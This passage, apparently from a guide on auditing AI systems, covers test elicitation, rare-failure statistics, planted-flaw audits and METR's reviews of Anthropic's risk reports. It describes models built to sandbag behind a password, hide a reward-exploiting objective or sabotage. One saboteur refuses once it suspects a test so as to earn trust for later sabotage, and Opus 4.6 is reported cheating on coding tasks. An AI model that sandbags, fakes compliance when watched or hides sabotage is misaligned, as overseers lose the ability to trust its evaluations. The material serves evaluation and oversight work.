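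While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. People who tried the original question in each group answered correctly 91% of the time.

The scores also depended on elicitation, in this case how much the models reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for 16 right answers was 35% at a low reasoning setting and 68% at its highest. A tester who used only the low setting would have made the model look about half as reliable.

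Another choice was to count refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score from 67% to 63%. Counting refusals this way makes sense for customers, who want harmless questions answered. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that could do a task but refused would be scored as unable to do it.

Weak elicitation also suits a developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold. Suppose a score of 60% on a hacking test would require stronger security, and a model scores 55% with a simple prompt. If better tools could add ten points, the test hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance on this problem from a network of government AI institutes. The network advises testers to improve elicitation in rounds, match settings and scoring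 rules when they compare models, and keep proper logs. The French institute adds that testers should first work out which decision the test is for and which results would change it.

### What people can do with a model's help

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

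Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The result was surprisingly weak for models that had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark would not have revealed these problems, because it doesn't test whether a beginner knows what to ask, notices a mistake or can carry out the instructions by hand.

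The trial doesn't prove that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

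Human studies are also slow. This one ran in the summer of 2025 and was published in February 2026, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model but would struggle to run an eight-week trial on each. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for deciding which models need a human study than for replacing one.

### Behaviour and the arithmetic of rare failures

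The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical test of behaviour. The test used Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model sets up a situation and plays the other characters while the model being tested responds. Each of the 16 scenarios gave the tested model an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. Each model went through every scenario 20 times, which made 320 runs per model.

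An AI judge graded each run from 1 to 10, and a grade of 7 or more meant the model had attempted or carried out a clear violation. The testers dropped runs if the model seemed to recognise the test or never reached the decision, if the setup was faulty, or if there was too little evidence of what had happened. The final score was the share of the remaining runs that had a violation.

Suppose the testers dropped 20 of the 320 runs and found no violations in the other 300. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

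p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the violation rate, so a perfect record in 300 runs could still mean one violation in every 100 uses. Kelly and colleagues allowed for the same uncertainty when several models got at least one answer right in all 136 groups, reporting 100% with an interval that went down to 97.3%.

It is also easy to miss a rare behaviour completely. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs is

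1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

If a model does something harmful in about one of every 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular model might face a million similar situations, and would then do the harmful thing about 1,000 times.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the judge catches every violation. If it misses half of them, 300 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of about 2%. The figures also assume the runs are independent, but 20 runs of one scenario have a lot in common. In the extreme case, each scenario either always triggers the behaviour or never does, so the test has only 16 independent results. Even if all 16 are clean, up to 17% of such scenarios could plausibly trigger the behaviour. Testers who can do more runs should usually write new scenarios instead of repeating the old ones.

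The rate also depends on which scenarios the tester chooses. A tester who deliberately writes provocative ones will see more violations than customers would. For this reason, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) uses its scores only to compare models that went through the same tests. A threshold such as "violations in fewer than 1% of runs" means little without a fixed set of scenarios and an estimate of how often similar situations arise in real use.

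### Safeguards and weak attackers

The result of a safeguard test depends on the attackers as well as the model. Some of these attackers are now AI models, and according to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing automated auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the harmful result. When that happens, the safeguards look better than they are.

Testers can check for this by first sending the same attacks to a version without safeguards. In the invented risk register, the 410 attacks that worked without the classifier show that the attackers were competent. If only 15 had worked without it, the 12 that got past it would suggest that the classifier did almost nothing.

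A low failure rate can also mislead, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past a filter, the failure rate is 0.1% until someone posts that prompt online. After that, it could be close to 100% for anyone who copies it. This is another reason to report the attackers' effort as well as their success rate.

### How often auditors find a planted flaw

When an audit finds no problem, the model may not have one, or the auditors may have missed it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists the difficulty of telling these cases apart as one of the two main problems with alignment audits. The other is how much of researchers' time the audits take. Researchers can estimate how much auditors miss by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to look for it.

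In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

One model isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and extra training had taught it not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent, so the researchers could repeat each search 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each search and succeeded if any was right.

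The agent succeeded 36% of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58%. That tool used another AI model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspected the model's internals did worse overall than the best tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

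The agent didn't always use its tools well. It never used a simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the searches where that version was available. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of faults. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%. White-box access therefore helps only if the auditor can tell which evidence to trust.

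Newer tools have made modest progress. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The agent succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool they tested. When they applied the add-on to a copy of the model from the 2025 exercise, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, but never the objective behind them.

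Anthropic has trained models to translate another model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor using these translations, without access to the training data, found a planted motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. That was still much better than the success rate with other tools, which was under 3%.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small part of a model, often 3% to 10% of its adjustable parameters, on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour learned it more easily than one that didn't. The method separated five flawed models from five clean ones after ten kinds of prompt had failed to do so.

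The auditor doesn't have to find the situation that triggers the behaviour, but does have to guess what the behaviour is and have another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### False alarms

The 2025 exercise and AuditBench included no clean models, so they wouldn't reveal an auditor who simply accused every model of having a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included several clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

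One team at the UK's AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two were made to sandbag, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly flagging all three that didn't.

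The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but they found that training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This training sometimes improved clean models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

In a capability test, the auditor can report the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. Getting that higher score requires permission to train the model, which many outside auditors don't have. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well on models that have learned on their own to sandbag.

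Treutlein and colleagues had much better results with a simpler problem. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two clean versions. A human auditor worked with an automated agent, which had produced about 2,100 test conversations. Within two hours, the auditor identified all three sabotaging models with more than 97% confidence, and put the chance that either clean model had been trained to sabotage below 50%.

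The automated agent exposed only one of the three in its own reports. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but in too few conversations to change the average scores noticeably. For example, if ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 instead of 1, the average would rise by only 0.04 points. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages are a poor summary of rare but serious behaviour, so an auditor should ask to see the worst cases.

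False alarms also limit what auditors can conclude from a single warning. With the add-on from Shenoy and colleagues, the two sandbagging models from AISI's exercise reported some kind of sandbagging in 33% of their answers. Similar models that didn't sandbag reported it in 16%. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single report would be right only about 19% of the time. Auditors can set a stricter cut-off, but then they miss more real cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three ways of catching lies by eight models with planted goals. With a cut-off meant to flag at most 2% of honest answers, each method typically caught about 40% of the lies.

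None of these rates applies directly to real models. A flaw that researchers plant with narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. But a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors lose a clue that a real schemer might leave. The experiments show that auditors can catch careless sabotage but often miss well-hidden flaws, sometimes even with access to the model's internals.

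### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test is useful only if the model acts much the same way outside it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, can make its behaviour differ. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a fictional employee ordered a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur wrote, "Is this real or a test?", reasoned that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and then refused. A judge who saw only the refusal would have given it a good mark.

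Other models may suspect a test without writing it down. When Anthropic translated Claude's internal activity into text, it found signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The translations sometimes contain invented details, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But they suggest that excluding runs in which a model mentions a test, as the Beam testers did, misses some runs in which it suspected one without mentioning it.

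In August 2026, Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested a related ability they call user awareness. They kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can show the model the user's email address. The researchers varied this address, the name of the working folder and a file of notes about the user.

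The researchers created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude completed the same 100 or so items on each of four tasks. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to potentially harmful requests.

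With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average effects are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence dropped by 5 percentage points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought such treatment.

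Claude's written reasoning rarely revealed the cause. It mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. The researchers then used Askell's name to compare 24 models from several companies. With that name, 22 of the models were less confident about their own behaviour than they were with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. An auditor who relies on reading a model's reasoning would miss most of these shifts.

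The study has important limits. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small trial and dropped others that hadn't, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. They also measured answers to fixed questions rather than long pieces of work. The results show that models react to who appears to be using them, but not that they hide dangerous behaviour from testers.

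Auditors should still run some tests from ordinary-looking accounts. When the researchers repeated the study on GLM-5.2, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research caused the second-largest overall shift of all 280 identities. A result from one identity could be a fluke, but an evaluator who logs in with a safety organisation's address may not see what ordinary customers see.

### Whether real conversations make better tests

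There are good reasons to test models on real conversations. Anthropic's figure of under 1% suggests that Claude seldom suspects a test in ordinary use. Real users are also less predictable than invented ones. In a study of whether models disclose that they are AI, UK AISI found that people's questions varied far more than machine-written ones, and that only 31% of people asked directly. It warned that narrow or artificial questions could give a false picture of how models behave in use. Zhong and colleagues worry similarly about tests full of made-up people and companies.

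The main objection is that ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations that worry auditors most. Few users give Claude both a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, as one of Anthropic's simulations does. A model that behaves well in a million requests for recipes and spreadsheets may never have had a reason and an opportunity to do serious harm. The rate of suspicion in real conversations may also be low partly because they are mundane. If so, replacing the blackmail test with real conversations would remove the suspicion by leaving out the situation the auditor wanted to test.

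An experiment by Treutlein and colleagues gives this objection some support. They took transcripts of real customers' coding sessions and had the saboteurs write new replies at single points in them. Two of the three saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of these replies. If the rate were 0.5%, a sample of 200 replies would contain no blatant sabotage more than a third of the time. The automated agent, which could invent tempting situations, drew clear examples of sabotage from all three.

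There are practical problems too. A new model has no real users before release, so testers have to replay conversations with older models. That works for a single reply, but if the new model edits a different file than the old one did, the rest of the recorded session no longer fits. The developer also holds the conversations. Anthropic's sample contained only users who had agreed to let the company train on their data, and they may differ from other users. A random sample would also include very few of the people whom models treat differently.

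Auditors can better estimate how often common failures happen by studying real conversations, but they are more likely to find rare and serious failures by inventing situations. They could partly combine the two methods by taking a real coding session, adding an opportunity for sabotage, and running it under several user names. The model might notice the addition, so they would also need to run the original session and check whether the model behaves differently in the two versions before the opportunity appears.

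## A worked case: outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Testing a model is only part of checking a risk report, because a developer can build a weak argument on sound tests. In five reviews published between October 2025 and November 2026, METR checked Anthropic's arguments against evidence that was mostly not public. METR mostly agreed that the risks were low but found faults in Anthropic's reasoning.

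In the first three reviews, METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR could therefore agree with a claim and still conclude that Anthropic hadn't shown it to be true.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Effect on the text |
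|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot sabotage report | Unredacted report and internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff | Review before publication, to prevent leaks | None |
| March 2026: sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
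| May 2026: automated research, February report | The survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, an internal review, some monitoring results | Redaction and veto | None |
| October 2026: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report, and nothing else | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026: automated research, August report | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of anything non-public | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

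Anthropic let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed one.

### The pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument relied mainly on three claims: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, they couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and they were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

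METR couldn't test every assumption behind its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny in writing. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that the model had never appeared to underperform on purpose during training. A third was that METR's access let it get roughly the same performance out of the model as Anthropic could.

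METR asked Anthropic to show the completed checklist to its employees so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but it had done only one interview by the time of publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence for ten answers, though, and METR wasn't able to publish the answers.

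The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked its records, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have discovered this on its own.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning, because a model might not need to reason in writing to act on a bad motive or recognise a test. METR also thought Anthropic might have overstated what it could learn from exercises in which auditors search for a planted flaw. The planted behaviours were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that auditors would catch a subtle one.

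An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, so someone who reads only the two published documents will underestimate how much the review changed.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic gave the same rating, "very low but not negligible", to the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed again, but METR said it was "uncertain" about one of the four claims behind the rating, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests.

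METR had seen misbehaviour that those tests missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's methods differed between the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Tests that miss this kind of misbehaviour may miss others, though cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting against a developer. METR also expected that the model could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the results.

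Anthropic's private answers sometimes both raised and lowered METR's confidence. One experiment had suggested that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had found.

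METR also noticed a missing assumption when it compared the report with the earlier pilot report. The pilot report's argument had relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since a model might find more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. METR thought the new argument still needed that assumption and should state it.

METR admitted it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was also unhappy that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In March it treated the wording of the survey result as a minor issue, but it commented further two months later.

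### The survey in the February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because models were scoring near the maximum, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the key threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software.

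METR obtained the questionnaire for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

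The survey's wording also favored one answer. Its title included the safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and employees read in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs to that decision. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated these as minor issues and thought it was reasonable to tell people the purpose. But an employee who was unsure could easily tell which answer the company expected.

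Eleven of the 16 employees chose "unlikely", three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged the last five directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, but Anthropic questioned only the people who gave worrying answers, so the corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

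One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a "no".

| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

In its original review, METR rated this miscount a significant issue. The error barely changes the average opinion, but Anthropic had reported unanimity, and the miscounted person was one of the five who had first given a worrying answer. One person also makes a difference in a sample this small. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, no dissenters would be consistent with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing, and one dissenter with up to about 26%.

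METR had missed the error in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned that this was wrong through correspondence with Anthropic for the second review. A reviewer who accepts a company's summary can repeat its mistake, even one with a good deal of private material, as METR had.

METR also raised an objection to Anthropic's logic that better survey methods wouldn't have resolved. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous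 kinds of research, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

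Some of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of uneventful use can show that Anthropic was right, but not that it had good grounds for its decision in February. An auditor who reports only "we agree that the risk is very low" would miss this distinction, and the company might then use an equally weak survey for a more capable model.

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version allows for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped its complaint about the miscount and had no others about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original. If it had published only the updated version, there would be little record of the error.

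### Two reviews of the August report

The August report's misalignment chapter made eight numbered claims to support a rating of "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their check for METR "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because they started before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR.

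Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its claims fit together and whether the developer has considered the obvious objections. For example, in both of its reviews of sabotage risk, METR raised the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than Anthropic believed, and Anthropic later listed this among the limitations of its argument. But reviewers can't recount survey responses or find an experiment that went wrong without the underlying records.

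METR had far more material for the chapter on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress was one of two ways to cross the company's threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's own calculation from the private numbers gave a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

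The public sentence was literally consistent with 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. If errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be almost an even chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic had a reason to put the chance lower, but readers of the public report didn't know that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible.

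The definition of the threshold made the margin even smaller. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Speed-ups from more computing power or other inputs don't count. A company with a central estimate just below 2 and models that are still improving could therefore cross the threshold by expecting a doubling it hasn't yet observed.

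In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. However, someone who reads only the overall rating of "low" can't tell whether the threshold had been crossed.

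### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

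The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index since October 2025 with their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If they had gained 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since (both rates are invented), the acceleration would be 1.9.

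| METR's estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, so the wider range is a better guide to how much is unknown. At the low end of that range, Anthropic had hardly sped up. The figure with all developers included was lower, METR suggested, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

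Anthropic's unreleased models made a large difference to the evidence on whether progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. The scores of newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain, and even a complete record of public releases would not have included those scores.

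The estimate also has limits that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

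This problem will probably recur, because evidence about what makes one company's research faster is also useful to its competitors. The better the evidence for this risk, the more reason a company has to keep it secret. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so the missing pages might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

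### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. It uses a simple model of progress:

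software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has a good reason to buy more chips. If it also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. AI labour alone would then account for 0.46 of the extra 1.0, and the rest would require the additional compute.

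Whether this contradicts METR depends partly on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for both parts. But Anthropic's threshold separates acceleration due to AI from acceleration due to compute, so an auditor would have to decide how to treat those chips.

The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than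 OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but is harder to reconcile with the 80% estimate for the current acceleration. A one-off improvement in training should produce a faster but steady pace, while AI that speeds up research on better AI could make the pace keep rising. There is only about a year of data since the change, so the index alone can't easily distinguish the two explanations. METR's internal evidence might help, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

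### Anthropic's threshold statement

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its two documents that week. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had read only the redacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

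On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It relied on the part of its policy that covers expected progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's analysts had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, because they had estimated that progress was already about twice as fast.

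The timing doesn't prove that METR's work changed Anthropic's mind, since the company had already been preparing readers for the announcement. But the statement matters for later audits because it meets one of the policy's two conditions for a full outside review of a risk report. The November assessment suggests that heavy redactions are likely to meet the other.

### A procedure for checking a risk report

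An auditor could use METR's checks on another developer's report, in roughly this order:

1. Copy out the conclusion in the developer's exact words, with the models and dates it covers. METR's May verdict applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it couldn't reassure anyone about the newer Mythos Preview.
2. List the claims that the conclusion depends on. For each one, find the evidence that would do the most damage if it were wrong, and start there.
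3. Get that evidence in its original form and recount it. For a survey, this means the questionnaire, the first answers, the blanks and any follow-up. For a test, it means the transcripts and the runs that failed.
4. Assume that every number is right, and ask whether the conclusion follows.
5. Ask the company to confirm in writing any assumption that can't be tested, then interview employees who haven't seen its answers.
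6. Compare the public version with the private one and with the previous report. Look for estimates that have become vaguer, thresholds that have moved and assumptions that have disappeared.
7. Look for evidence that the developer didn't select, such as independent tests or incidents since release. Record its date, because later evidence can't justify an earlier decision.
8. Check each redaction. METR asked whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the passage affected any of its disagreements. In March, it found that one passage redacted as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.
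9. Give one verdict on the conclusion and another on the evidence for it. Review the report as the developer first published it, even if a correction is coming, and state what control the developer had over the review.

People without inside access can list a report's claims, test its logic, compare it with earlier reports and look for outside evidence, but they can't check the original evidence.

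The procedure works for simpler claims too. Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening program says that none of its 20 clients has found any bias (another invented example). The auditor asks for the replies and learns that 12 clients said no and eight never answered, so the vendor has made the same mistake as Anthropic by counting missing replies as noes. The 12 replies are also weak evidence, because a client that has never calculated an impact ratio wouldn't know whether there was any bias to report. The auditor would therefore learn more by getting the application logs from all 20 clients and calculating the ratios than by chasing the eight missing replies.

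## Writing the audit opinion and judging its reliability

After checking the evidence, the auditor writes a conclusion for people who will never see most of it. These readers may be deciding whether to buy a hiring tool, or whether to insure or investigate an AI developer, so they need to know what the auditor examined and how far to trust the result.

### What the report has to state

Brundage and colleagues want reports on frontier developers to include the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations for fixing problems. The scope should mention anything the auditor left out and why, such as that they ran out of time or were refused access. The table shows an example for an invented audit of the CV-screening program.

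| The report states | Entry |
|---|---|
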